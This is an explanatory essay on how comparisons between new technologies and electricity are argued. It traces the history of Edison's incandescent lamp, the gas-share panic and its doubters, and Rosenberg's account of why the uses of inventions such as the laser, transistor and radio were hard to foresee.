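# Electricity, candles and the long-run value of new technologies: what historical analogies can show

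## What is claimed when a new technology is compared with electricity?

People who argue about the value of a new technology often compare it with electricity, whose value nobody now disputes. Electric light and power came into commercial use in the last decades of the nineteenth century. Over the next half-century they displaced gas, oil and candles in the home and much of the steam power in factories. People who call something "the new electricity" are predicting that it will follow a similar course. They are usually also answering sceptics, since electricity had sceptics too.

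One often-repeated form of the comparison is about lighting: "The electric light did not come from the continuous improvement of candles." Writers on management credit the line to Oren Harari (1949–2010), a business professor at the University of San Francisco. The speaker and author Michael McQueen quotes it without citing a book, speech or date. So does Easton (2017), a marketing executive in the drug industry, in *The Electric Light Did Not Come From Continuous Improvement of Candles*. That article, published seven years after Harari's death, is the earliest dated use found in searches. Harari may well have said it (one of his books is titled *Jumping the Curve*), but no primary source has been found. Solis (2025), in *Innovation Starts Where Certainty Ends*, offers business audiences a version about light bulbs and "better candles" without crediting anyone.

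The other famous line is that artificial intelligence is the new electricity. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera, made the comparison in a talk at Stanford when he was chief scientist at Baidu Research. "Just as electricity transformed almost everything 100 years ago," he said, he had a hard time thinking of an industry that AI would not transform in the next several years (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Andrew Ng*, 2017). Ng was claiming both that AI would affect almost every industry and that it would do so soon. Electricity is an odd comparison for the second claim, because it took about forty years to raise productivity in factories.

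The saying that electric light did not come from improving candles is about half right as history. *Cumulative Disruption* (Kastelle, 2010) reproduces figures for lighting efficiency (light per unit of energy) that show how little room for improvement the old methods had. A tallow candle of 1800 was only about a quarter more efficient than an oil lamp of 1750 BC, and a kerosene lamp of 1875 was about twice as efficient as the candle. The carbon-filament bulb of 1883 was then sixteen times as efficient as the kerosene lamp, a gain that better tallow could not have produced. But the tungsten bulb of 1920 was four and a half times as efficient as the carbon one, and that gain came from patient work on the bulb itself.

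Electric light had to compete with gas and oil lamps as well as candles, as Physics World's *Lighting the way* recounts, and since no electrical infrastructure existed, Thomas Edison designed his bulb with a whole system in mind. At least 20 other people can lay claim to the invention, according to the publisher's summary of *How Many Light Bulbs Does It Take to Change the World?*, a lecture by the science writer Matt Ridley. Ridley holds that the knowledge of the day was bound to produce a bulb sooner or later. On that view, electric light did come from continuous improvement, but in vacuum pumps, filaments and generators rather than candles.

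### General-purpose technologies

Economists call electricity and its supposed successors general-purpose technologies, meaning that many industries use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, contrasts steam power, which raised productivity across the economy, with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers.

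In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the definition of a general-purpose technology that most later work starts from. It has three parts. The technology spreads to most sectors, and it improves over time, which keeps lowering costs for its users. Jovanovic and Rousseau call these two features pervasiveness and improvement. Third, when the technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it also becomes more productive, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg named "innovational complementarities". Their example is the electric motor, which saved factories some energy but also let engineers design better factories, and those designs were inventions in their own right. A complementary innovation, in this sense, is another invention or reorganisation without which the central technology yields little.

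David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, prefer a set of criteria by Richard Lipsey, Cliff Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw, which they consider the most carefully developed. It has four items:

1. the technology has a lot of room to get better;
2. people can put it to many different uses;
3. it can find a place in many kinds of product and production process;
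4. it makes other technologies, present or future, much more valuable, and they do the same for it.

Items 2 and 3 are similar, but they can be separated by asking how many different jobs a technology does and, separately, in how many places people use it. The light bulb is in nearly every building but does one job, whereas electricity lights rooms, turns motors, heats furnaces and carries messages. The candle line is therefore about a product that replaced other products in an existing market, while Ng's line is about a source of power for which most of the eventual markets did not exist yet, though people tend to quote the two as if they made the same point.

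Many things meet the four criteria. The list by Lipsey and his co-authors includes the waterwheel, steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine, railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet, as well as ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg proposed the discipline of chemical engineering as another example. In 1999, David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand" and suspected that history was too short to contain so many separate revolutions.

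Their remedy was to rank the technologies. They suggested that some entries may be sub-categories of deeper breakthroughs, and that some episodes may involve several technologies coming together. In their account of American industry in the 1920s, they treat Henry Ford's assembly layout, automated handling of materials and continuous chemical processing as tributaries, and rank the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, above all three.

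If a new technology belongs on a list with both lasers and electricity, we learn something about what kind of technology it is but little about how large its effects are. This limits the label's use as an argument. Economists have had this dispute over computers. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that information technology does not measure up to electricity, while Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the two eras by the same sort of criteria and concluded that they are similar.

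### Long-run value

When people say a technology turned out to be worth more than anyone expected, they can mean several different quantities. The most important here is long-run value, which is the total benefit to people over decades minus the costs and harms, whether or not any of it appears in output statistics. It differs from profit and from gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, and the three can diverge.

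Profit is the part of a technology's value that sellers keep, and digital photography shows how small that part can be. McQueen, drawing on work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, reports that people now take more photographs every two minutes than in the whole nineteenth century. He also reports that digital pictures could never match the margins that film had earned for Kodak. If a Kodak forecaster had said in 1995 that there was no money in digital photography, the forecast would have been roughly right about the company's profits but a very poor guide to the technology's value to its users.

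GDP records what buyers pay and leaves out consumer surplus, which is what they would have paid beyond that. Light has become so cheap that its consumer surplus is very large. In Britain, a million lumen-hours (a standard measure of light) cost about £34,000 in the early fourteenth century and £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices, according to *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700* (Ortiz-Ospina and Arriagada, 2026). The light someone uses to read in bed tonight adds a fraction of a penny to GDP. Statisticians correct GDP for changes in price, but the correction mostly misses the benefit of a wholly new kind of good.

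GDP can also overstate the benefits of a technology. Kishtainy, drawing on the economic historian Robert Allen, describes how output per worker rose in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated. Wages caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. In the meantime, the power loom had ruined the hand-loom weavers, whom Friedrich Engels found in Manchester working eighteen-hour days for collapsing pay. A technology's long-run value should include their losses, but because it is a total, even a very large value is not evidence that a particular group was better off overall.

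### The argument in steps

With those terms in place, the reasoning behind most comparisons with electricity goes like this:

1. People who saw an older technology when it was young misjudged its long-run value, and usually put it too low.
2. The new technology resembles the older one.
3. So today's judgement of the new technology is probably wrong in the same direction.

Support for step 1 typically consists of embarrassing quotations, such as those in O'Reilly's *The Science of Innovation*. Erasmus Wilson, an Oxford professor, supposedly predicted in 1878 that the world would hear no more of electric light once the Paris Exhibition closed. Gottlieb Daimler, who built some of the first cars, supposedly said in 1901 that world demand would never pass a million because there would be too few chauffeurs. The book gives no sources for these quotations, so they are weak evidence of what anyone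 said. It also notes, more fairly, that Wilson's verdict was logically sound in 1878, when there was no electrical network to plug a lamp into. If the old forecasts were wrong but still the best anyone could have made at the time, step 1 remains true as a statement about error, but it doesn't show how to forecast better.

The label "general-purpose technology" usually comes in at step 2, but the list is so long that the label alone shows little. Two technologies may both spread to every industry without observers making the same mistake about both. For the mistake to recur, the new technology would need to share whatever misled people about the old one, such as a missing network or a factory layout that nobody had yet thought of.

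Step 3 also depends on whose judgement it refers to, and sceptics like Professor Wilson may now be hard to find. In 2017 Ng could still present himself as correcting an audience that underestimated AI's practical uses. By December 2025 the IMF's magazine had published an article on whether AI may rival steam, electricity and computing. Once the comparison with electricity is a common opinion, it is already part of "today's judgement", and an argument that this judgement is too low would have to show that the technology will outdo electricity.

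### Three lessons that people draw

The numbered argument is about size: new technologies are underrated. People take two other lessons from the same history, often in the same breath.

One claim is that payoffs come late, after what economists call a productivity lag, the years between a technology's first commercial use and its visible effect on productivity. Kishtainy relies on this claim, citing Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam brought its gains only after 1830, well into the Industrial Revolution. The explanation is that a general-purpose technology needs complementary innovations, which are slow and expensive to develop. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in a passage quoted in IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019), write that such technologies have great potential from the start but need large investments, many of them unmeasured,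 and "a fundamental rethinking of the organization of production itself".

The remaining lesson is that nobody can foresee the uses of a new technology, which is the most natural reading of the candle line. Someone who thinks in terms of candles will ask for a candle that drips less and will not foresee the radio.

These lessons are easy to confuse, and they support one another less than it seems. An investor in 1885 could have judged the eventual size of electric power perfectly and still lost everything by expecting electric factories within ten years. That investor needed the lesson about delay, and the lesson about underrating would have made things worse. The lesson about delay has its own weakness, because in its early years a technology that will succeed late looks just like one that will never succeed. And if no one can foresee a technology's uses, no one can foresee its failures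 or harms either. That uncertainty is a reason for a wide range of estimates, but it is not by itself a reason to expect the true figure to lie at the top of the range.

### What "act early" and "wait" can mean

People rarely make the comparison for its own sake. They want someone to do something, and here the vocabulary gets slippery.

"Act early" can mean early adoption, which is investing in a technology or using it before its value is clear. McQueen uses the candle line this way, with Kodak as the warning. Kodak is an awkward example because, by his own details, it invested early and heavily. It was working on ways to combine digital technology with film as early as 1981, put $500 million into a hybrid camera system in the 1990s, and bought one of the leading online photo-album companies in 2001. By McQueen's account, it failed because it kept film at the centre of everything it tried,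 a mistake a firm can make whether it invests early or late.

"Act early" can also mean setting rules or protections before a technology's harms are well known. If people underrate new technologies, they presumably underrate the harms as well as the benefits, so the premise used to argue for early adoption supports early safeguards equally well. Kishtainy's position is close to this. He expects AI's full economic effect to take time, but he still wants governments to steer the technology so that its gains reach most people.

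"Wait" has at least three meanings. An investor can withhold money until the returns are clearer, a company or hospital can keep a finished technology out of use until it has passed more tests, and a legislature can put off regulation until it knows what it would be regulating. Waiting in one of these ways often means moving quickly in another. If a legislature waits and firms do not, the technology arrives quickly and without rules, and both can cite the history of electricity to defend what they did.

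Ng's talk covers nearly the whole range of positions. He expected AI to transform almost every industry within years and said shortages of data and talent were slowing companies down, which is an early adopter's outlook. He advised waiting to address the danger of hostile machines, and compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. He wanted early protection for workers, with a government safety net that pays unemployed people to study. These positions need separate evidence about business returns, the behaviour of machines, and what happens to displaced workers. The comparison with electricity is relevant to business returns and displaced workers, but has very little to do with how machines behave.

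## What did people say about electric light when it was new?

The claim that people misjudge new technologies relies on electric light more than on any other example. Enough newspapers, letters and parliamentary papers survive from around 1880 to check it. But people used the term "electric light" for two quite different lamps, and a judgment about one often didn't apply to the other.

The electric lamp that people had seen was the arc lamp, in which a current jumps the gap between two carbon rods and heats their tips until they glare. Guarnieri (2015), in a history of lighting, describes how arc lamps spread in the 1870s through French factories, department stores and railway stations. In 1878 the Russian engineer Pavel Yablochkov's arc lamps, called "candles", lit the Avenue de l'Opéra in Paris. Guarnieri writes that the harsh light worked well in streets and large halls but was completely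 unsuitable for offices and homes. In the other kind of electric lamp, the incandescent lamp, a current heats a thin conductor, the filament, inside a glass bulb. Inventors had been trying to make one since the 1840s, but their filaments kept burning up.

Robert Louis Stevenson was writing about arc lamps. His essay *A Plea for Gas Lamps*, published in 1878, describes the new lights outside the Paris Opéra as "a lamp for a nightmare" and praises gas for a warm glow "fit to eat by". Engineers also thought arc lamps unsuited to homes, though people now quote the essay as an example of nostalgia resisting progress. When the City of London tried arc lamps in Billingsgate fish market that November, The Times' *The Electric Light in London* concluded that they suited streets but not yet interiors. The French engineer Hippolyte Fontaine, whose treatise Minerva Systems' *Who invented the electric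 light?* excerpts, thought gas, petroleum or even oil better for small, divided spaces. He was in business with the dynamo maker Zénobe Gramme, so he had no grudge against electricity. If Erasmus Wilson really did predict that electric light would vanish with the Paris Exhibition, he too meant arc lamps.

### Edison's announcement and the gas shares

In September 1878 Thomas Edison visited the workshop of William Wallace, a Connecticut brass founder who had built an arc-lighting system. Eight lamps burned at once, each as bright as 4,000 candles. The reporter who went along, quoted in Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, noted that dividing such a light into small ones was "a thing unknown to science". Within days Edison announced that he had done it. "I have it now!" he told the New York Sun, which published *Edison's Newest Marvel* on 16 September. He said he could run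 a thousand lamps from one machine, even ten thousand, and that the public would see them in a few weeks. According to the article, electricity could produce as much light as 1,000 cubic feet of gas for 12 to 15 cents, when that much gas cost $2.50 to $3 in New York.

Edison didn't have what he claimed to have. His lamp used a platinum wire, with a regulator to keep the wire from melting, and it never went on sale. But he had a reason to sound sure of himself. On 5 October, according to IEEE-USA InSight, he cabled his European representative that William H. Vanderbilt and friends were about to advance $50,000 for experiments.

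London investors believed Edison. On 7 October 1878 Gouraud telegraphed him about a "panic in gas shares". On 12 October The Spectator put the fall at 5 to 10 percent in many cases, and prices kept falling. *Fall in Gas Shares*, in New Zealand's Lyttelton Times, includes a London correspondent's table of prices, in which Imperial Continental shares fell from 173–178 in late August to 130–140 on 25 October, a drop of nearly a quarter. Edison was not the only cause, because the City of Glasgow Bank had collapsed at the start of October and shares in general were weak.

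Gas investors had also panicked before. In July 1877, news of Yablochkov's lamp cut the average gas share price by about a twelfth, The Spectator reported. By January 1880, when Edison cabled *Le Figaro* that his lamp was a success, the paper said French gas shareholders had been "so often scared by electricity" that they had stopped believing in it. British gas shares also recovered, according to John Munro's *Heroes of the Telegraph*. So in 1878 the people with the most money at stake made the opposite mistake to the one in the usual story. They sold because of a lamp that did not exist yet, and gas went on lighting most town houses for decades.

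The most careful reaction was a long article in The Spectator of the same 12 October. Its writer believed that Edison had subdivided the light, mostly because of Edison's record with the phonograph, but he did not believe the price. He correctly predicted that large-scale production would be costly and that insulation would need expensive work underground. He also expected the gas companies, with their capital and directors, to take much of the profit, which did not happen in Britain. He dismissed the talk of wires that would also supply heat and motive power as "dreams, or the careless suggestions of a man of genius".

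That last remark was his worst mistake, and it concerned the part of the announcement that wasn't about lamps. Edison had told the *Sun* that the same wire would run an elevator or a sewing machine and cook food. He was right about these more distant uses but wrong about the date and price of the lamp, which he was working on. *The Spectator*'s writer, who had sounder judgement, was right about the lamp's date and price but wrong about the other uses. He also raised a harm that few others mentioned: cheap light would remove the protection that darkness gave workers, for example in cotton fields and at harvest, and he doubted that this would add to human happiness.

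### Why experts doubted that the light could be divided

Subdivision meant running many small lamps from one supply, so that each room could have a light about as strong as a gas jet that could be switched on and off separately. Splitting the same power among several weaker arcs loses much of the light. Connecting small lamps in series, one after another along a single wire, does not suit houses because switching off one lamp breaks the circuit for all. Lamps can instead be connected in parallel, each on its own branch between two main wires. Each lamp then draws its own current, and the currents add up in the mains.

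William Preece, electrician to the British Post Office, argued in early 1879 that electric light could not be subdivided among many lamps. He reasoned that with a fixed electromotive force (the electrical pressure from the generator), the light of each lamp would fall with the square of the number of lamps in series, and with the cube of the number in parallel. He therefore called subdividing the light "an absolute ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. Preece was a leading electrician, and foreign physicists read him. Foussereau wrote a three-page notice of his paper, *The electric light*, in the *Journal de Physique* the same year.

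The heart of the matter fits in one formula. Let E be the electromotive force, r the resistance of the generator and mains together, R the resistance of one lamp and n the number of lamps in parallel. The heat produced in each lamp is

E² × R / (R + n × r)².

If the lamps have little resistance, n × r soon exceeds R as lamps are added, and the heat per lamp falls roughly with the square of n. The light falls faster still, because a cooler filament gives off less of its energy as visible light. If r is a tenth of an ohm and each lamp has a resistance of 1 ohm, going from one lamp to a hundred cuts the heat in each to a hundredth. For such lamps, Preece was right to call subdividing the electric light a will-o'-the-wisp.

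If each lamp instead has a resistance of 100 ohms, the same step from one lamp to a hundred leaves each with 83 percent of its heat. The only change is in the resistance, which Preece had assumed to be small. A lecturer whose text appeared in the *Chemical news and Journal of physical science* in 1880 identified the mistake. He said the loss that people had asserted "on very high authority" was partly real for arc lamps but "totally and absolutely erroneous" for incandescent ones.

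A lamp's resistance also determines how much copper the system needs. Power equals the square of the current times the resistance, so a 100-watt lamp of 1 ohm draws 10 amperes at 10 volts, while one of 100 ohms draws 1 ampere at 100 volts. If the wire to the lamp has a resistance of 0.1 ohm, it wastes 10 watts in the first case and 0.1 watt in the second. Alternatively, the engineer can accept a 10-watt loss with the second lamp and use a hundredth of the copper. Copper was the largest obstacle to lighting a whole district from one station, so high-resistance lamps made it possible to go beyond demonstrations and run such a system as a business.

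Edison therefore used a filament of high resistance, which has to be long, very thin, or both. Earlier inventors had avoided thin carbon because it burns up at once in air. According to Guarnieri, it became usable because of the mercury pump that Hermann Sprengel invented in 1865, which could reduce the air pressure in a bulb to about a millionth of an atmosphere. Edison also built a generator with very little internal resistance, which kept r small.

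### Parliament and the doubters of 1879

By March 1879, while Edison was still looking for a suitable filament, British towns and companies had promoted about 35 private bills asking Parliament for powers to supply electric light. That month the House of Commons set up a select committee under the chemist Lyon Playfair. Its terms, in Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity*, were to consider whether local authorities should be able to adopt lighting schemes, and on what conditions, if any, gas and other public companies might supply electric light; they did not include assessing Edison's lamp.

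Sir William Thomson, the physicist later known as Lord Kelvin, told the committee that a copper wire half an inch thick could carry 21,000 horsepower for 300 miles at 80,000 volts, according to Chest of Books' *Electrical Transmission And Storage Part 2*. Engineers did not transmit power at that voltage until the twentieth century.

The committee reported in June 1879. According to History Today's *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry*, it seems to have doubted that much legislation was needed yet, but it opposed giving gas companies powers to supply electric light. Hansard records that in July the member in charge of private bills told the House that no gas company had received these powers, though three or four town corporations had taken up the committee's terms. The committee's caution was reasonable given the lamps of the time. Its report also did much to prevent the gas companies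 from owning the new light, as *The Spectator* had forecast they would.

Other verdicts of that year were harsher. W. H. Stone published "The Electric Light" in the *Popular Science Review* in January and "The Collapse of the Electric Light" in June. Ptak (2008), a bookseller, grants that Stone was right in a limited way, since the better lamp was still some months away. Mattieu Williams had helped to promote an incandescent lamp thirty years earlier. In February 1879 he called the electric lamps made up to then a splendid scientific success but, wherever cost mattered, "a complete and hopeless failure" (quoted in The Engineer's *This week in 1882*).

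### The lamp of October 1879

The carbon filament that finally worked was a charred cotton thread. In old age Edison remembered the test of 21 and 22 October 1879 as lasting about 45 hours, though Guarnieri says that year's lamp lasted 14. In December the *New York Herald* announced a triumph. It also defended Edison against a doubter, the physicist Henry Morton, in an essay titled *Farthing Candle Science and the Electric Light*.

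The most useful attack came from London, because its writer gave figures. The Engineer's *January 1880* looks back at the journal's article of that month, which called the lamp "a pretty toy and nothing more". The writer said that such lamps had come and gone by the hundred, and predicted that this one would not last half a year at four or five hours a night. He also called it "simply preposterous" that anyone could make a bulb with a near-perfect vacuum and platinum clamps for a shilling, or 25 cents.

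Half a year at four or five hours a night is between 730 and 910 hours. The October lamp had lasted 45 at most, so he was right about that lamp. But later in 1880 Edison switched to carbonised bamboo, and Guarnieri credits that lamp with 1,200 hours. In a letter to Sherburne Eaton of 23 July 1882, Edison wrote that his company counted on an average of 600 hours and knew the lamps would last almost twice as long. The writer had set a good test, and Edison's lamp met it within about two years.

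The doubter was right about price for longer. Edison's letter puts the cost of a ten-candle lamp, the hardest kind to make, at 50 cents or more, at least double the figure that *The Engineer* had ridiculed. But Edison estimated that 1,000 cubic feet of gas gave as much light as 3,000 candles burning for an hour. A ten-candle lamp that lasted 600 hours therefore replaced about 2,000 cubic feet of gas, worth $5 to $6 at New York's 1878 prices. Even a 50-cent bulb was a small expense by comparison, so the doubter was wrong to treat the error in the publicity as a flaw in the business.

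### Pearl Street and the price of the light

Edison had promised success within a "few weeks", but his first permanent central station in New York opened four years later, at 257 Pearl Street on 4 September 1882. Besides a lamp, he needed meters, fuses, underground conductors and a way to use less copper. *Thomas Alva Edison*, a biography of 1910, says that his "feeder and main" layout, for which he sought a patent in August 1880, saved seven-eighths of the cost of the chief conductors.

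*Edison's Illuminators*, from the Thomas A. Edison Papers, includes the *New York Herald*'s report of the opening, with editors' notes. Some onlookers were disappointed at first, because they knew arc lamps and had expected a glare. They changed their minds when they remembered that this light was for indoor use, where a soft light was better.

The *Herald* reported about 3,000 lamps glowing that night, but the Edison company reported only 2,323 installed by mid-October. Press reports of the time need some discounting, because an Edison executive wrote that summer that the *Tribune* would give the best notice to whichever lighting company paid most for copies. Customer counts also vary, with MoneyWeek's *4 September 1882* giving 59 at the end of the first month and Guarnieri giving 80 for the early plant. By February 1883 about 4,100 lamps were connected, but on average only about 1,000 were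 burning at any time.

The promised price of electric light had meanwhile climbed. In 1878, as much light as 1,000 cubic feet of gas gave was supposed to cost 12 to 15 cents. By 1880 Edison was quoting $1.50, about ten times as much, though still well below the 1878 price of gas. When the station opened, the *New York Daily Graphic* thought it "by no means certain that gas will be driven out of general use", even if the experiment met all of Edison's predictions. This was a good forecast, since gas lamps remained competitive until improved tungsten bulbs beat them for good, which Guarnieri dates to around 1913.

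Gas had already cut the cost of lighting by about three-quarters compared with candles and oil lamps, so a town household still burning candles could have cut most of its lighting bill by switching to gas. The electric light of the 1880s had a clearer advantage over gas in comfort and convenience than in cost.

### The British bubble of 1882

In Britain, the enthusiasts were soon badly wrong too. An exhibition of electric lighting at the Crystal Palace in early 1882 impressed even *The Engineer*, two years after its "pretty toy" remark. *Electric Lighting*, in the New Zealand Herald, described a "mania for electric companies" in London by the summer. Investors rushed any scheme that could "show a spark of electricity". Most of the projects descended from the Anglo-American Brush company, which made arc-lighting equipment and whose £4 shares had sold at £39.

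The crash came the same year. In his late-1880s book *Central-Station Electric Lighting*, the engineer Killingworth Hedges put the money subscribed at £500,000 and doubted whether the surviving companies were worth a tenth of it. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let a local authority buy out a supply company after 21 years. *The False Start*, a study of British electrification between 1880 and 1888, finds that the Act inhibited investment but did not stop entrepreneurs who saw the possibilities. The little money invested after the crash went more into selling current than into making equipment. When electrification began in earnest after 1888, Britain had few strong engineering firms to carry it out, and the work was slow and expensive. Other historians blame the boom itself more, because share prices had risen so far ahead of demand that the first ordinary profits shocked investors.

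Either way, investors had bought into the right technology years too early and at ten times the price, which did some harm to the technology as well. The doubters' mistakes did not do comparable harm. I know of no evidence that the sarcasm in *The Engineer* delayed the light bulb.

Supply then spread town by town. In 1889 *The Lighting of London*, in The Spectator, predicted that every Londoner, broadly speaking, would be able to light his house by electricity within months, though not everyone who could get a supply could afford it. Leamington Spa had a public supply in 1887, but according to britelechist (2024), an online history of British electricity supply, towns of similar or smaller size such as Hove, Peterborough and Workington got theirs in 1892, 1900 and 1925 respectively. For the United States, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, reports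 that 3 percent of all homes, and 8 percent of those in towns and cities, had electric light in 1899. Someone who said in 1880 that electric light would not replace gas in ordinary homes within twenty years would have been right.

### Three quotations to distrust

Much of the popular case depends on remarks that are hard to trace. The best known is attributed to Michael Faraday, who discovered how to generate a current with a moving magnet. When a politician asked what use electricity was, he supposedly replied that the government would soon be able to tax it. Today in Science History's *You will soon be able to tax it!* traces the line to the 1899 edition of W. E. H. Lecky's *Democracy and Liberty*. Lecky, writing more than thirty years after Faraday's death, got the story from a friend of Faraday's. He referred only to "an important new discovery in science", which later writers changed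 to electricity.

Snopes considers the story apocryphal because it appears in no letter, newspaper or biography of Faraday's time, and because William Gladstone was not prime minister while Faraday was alive. The second objection applies to later versions but not to Lecky's, which does not call Gladstone prime minister. Gladstone was Chancellor of the Exchequer in the 1850s, and so responsible for taxes. In a rival anecdote Faraday answers "What good is a new-born baby?", and the existence of two different replies is another reason for doubt. *Authenticity of Scientific Anecdotes* (1946), a note in *Nature*, discusses both versions.

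The exact wording of Edison's promise to make electricity so cheap that only the rich will burn candles is also doubtful. Wikiquote attributes it to a statement he made to a reporter at an early showing of the lamp. A blog post, *We will make electric light so cheap that only the rich will* (2011), has "electric light" instead of "electricity" and gives the date as 1879, without a source. Edison often talked to reporters and made wilder promises, so it is plausible that he said something like this.

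The weakest of the three is the verdict, attributed to a British parliamentary committee and usually dated 1878, that Edison's light was good enough for "our transatlantic friends" but unworthy of the attention of practical or scientific men. No source from the time has turned up for it. The committee on electric lighting first sat in 1879, and it was deciding who might supply electric light, not judging Edison's lamp. Its chairman, Playfair, was curious about the lamp. On 27 October 1879, five days after the thread filament passed its test, he wrote to Edison to ask whether he could visit the Menlo Park laboratory before sailing home, and whether the light was ready to show.

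## Why are the eventual uses of an invention hard to foresee?

In October 1878, a writer in *The Spectator* judged Edison's lamp more accurately than most people did, but dismissed electric motors as a dream in the same article. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected many such lapses and tried to explain them in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a paper for a 1996 conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. He thought that once an invention works, new questions arise about what it is for and what else it needs, and these concerned him more than whether it would work. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, by contrast, had encouraged people to think that the first commercial success settles the big questions and leaves the rest to "mere imitators".

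He gave five main causes. All his cases are technologies that became important, so they can explain why people underrated successes but not how often people overrated failures.

### Early versions are poor

ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Even if each tube had only a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour, a machine that needed all 18,000 would break down about every five and a half hours and would run for a full day without a failure only about one time in 75. Rosenberg says that people who looked at ENIAC in the late 1940s and expected computers to have only a few customers were not foolish. Their mistake was to assume that later computers would be like it, when they became far smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable.

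Experts made the same mistake about the jet engine. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged it quite impractical to power an aircraft with a gas turbine, concluding that the engine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when piston engines weighed just over one. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the committee's estimate was nearly forty times too high. (Rosenberg took these figures from a 1977 book on telecommunications, whose source was a US Navy bulletin, so they may not be exact.) A German jet aircraft had flown in August 1939, but because of secrecy the committee evidently did not know what engineers elsewhere had achieved. Part of its error was therefore ignorance of existing technology rather than a failure of foresight.

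According to surveys over a number of years that Rosenberg cites, about 80 percent of industrial research and development goes into improving existing products. Most of the work on a successful technology therefore happens after the first version, which is the only one an early forecaster can examine.

### The missing half

The laser is Rosenberg's best example of a missing complementary innovation. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on it. Charles Townes, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the physics, recalled that they refused because light waves "had never been of any importance to communications", which was true at the time. To carry a telephone call over any distance, a laser beam needs something to travel through, and the glass fibres of the early 1960s, which doctors used for looking into the stomach, were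 not good enough.

Better optical fibre made the laser useful for telephone calls. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre cable, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s nearly 1.5 million. To judge the laser's value correctly, the lawyers would also have had to foresee the improvement in fibre. Rosenberg notes that even in 1981 an excellent book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss optical fibre.

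The transistor, a small solid device that can do the work of a vacuum tube, had a similar start. *The New York Times* reported it in a weekly radio column and suggested that it might improve hearing aids. (Rosenberg dates this to December 1947, when Bell Labs made the first transistor, but the public announcement came in mid-1948.) At the time, some people saw the computer as a room-sized machine full of unreliable tubes, while others saw the transistor as a part for hearing aids. Computers needed transistors and turned out to be their great use, so a good forecast of either depended on a good forecast of the other.

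The missing piece can also be a very simple part. In the early 1930s the aircraft designer John Northrop enclosed his planes' fixed wheels in streamlined metal "trousers" rather than make them retract. Retracting wheels were heavier and harder to maintain, and the hydraulic cylinders that raised them tended to leak. According to the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996), the rubber O-ring, which Niels Christensen had perfected while working on car brakes, solved the leaks in 1940.

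Some complements to a new technology develop quickly. After the dynamos of the early 1880s made electricity cheaper, an industry using it to make aluminium grew up almost at once, but factories took decades to make good use of electric motors.

### Seeing a new system as an addition to the old one

The eventual use of railways was hard to foresee from the first few lines. In the 1830s and 1840s people thought of railways as feeders to the canals, to be built where the ground was too difficult for a waterway. Each line on its own did fit that description, because a railway from a mine to a canal serves one route. But railways that join ten towns to one another serve 45 pairs of towns, and the canals are no longer the main routes.

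Rosenberg says the same happened with the telephone, which people first saw mainly as a business instrument like the telegraph. His evidence is the title of Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 patent, "Improvements in Telegraphy", but it is weaker than it looks. According to Michael Wolff's article in the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum (1976), the title came from Bell's work on a telegraph that could send several messages over one wire. His backer, Gardiner Hubbard, would have preferred him to stick to that project.

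The first telephone advertisement compared the telephone with the telegraph point by point. The telephone needed no skilled operator, and it carried 100 to 200 words a minute against the telegraph's 15 to 20. Bell's partners made this comparison because their customers knew the telegraph, but they were already offering the telephone for household conversation as well. The same advertisement offered a pair of telephones "for social purposes" at $20 a year, half the business rate.

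In 1915 J. J. Carty was chief engineer of AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, whose business was wired telephony. He said that the wireless telephone would mainly reach places where nobody could string wires, and would act as "a feeder" to the wired system.

### Uses in other industries

The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines, and for a long time people saw it only as a pump. Pumping needs only an up-and-down stroke, but a textile mill needs steady rotation, so the engine had to change before a mill owner could use it. After a series of improvements, steam drove textile mills and ironworks, then locomotives and ships. Before the Civil War, its main use in the United States was in transport. Later in the century it generated electricity, and electric motors and the steam turbine then replaced the older steam engine. An eighteenth-century mine owner who understood the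 pump perfectly could not have foreseen these uses, because most of the industries concerned did not yet exist in a form that could use it.

Medicine has many examples of uses found later. Beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, were introduced to treat two conditions, and by the time Rosenberg wrote, doctors were using them for more than 20, including alcoholism. Aspirin had been on sale for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces the risk of heart attacks.

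Specialists can find it harder than outsiders to believe in a distant use. Howard Aiken, a Harvard physics instructor and computer pioneer, built machines to solve differential equations. In 1956 he said that if the logic of such a machine also suited a department store's billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". It did suit billing, because both jobs consist of long sequences of simple operations on stored numbers. Aiken knew those operations as well as anyone, but he was thinking about what the machine was for.

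### Needs that nobody had identified

Guglielmo Marconi expected to sell his wireless to steamship companies, newspapers and navies, which wanted to send private messages between places that no wire could connect. For them, it was a defect that anyone with a receiver could listen in. When somebody proposed public broadcasting, a man who later became a leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass audience. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little schooling, imagined news and music reaching every household, and his company, RCA, went on to sell both.

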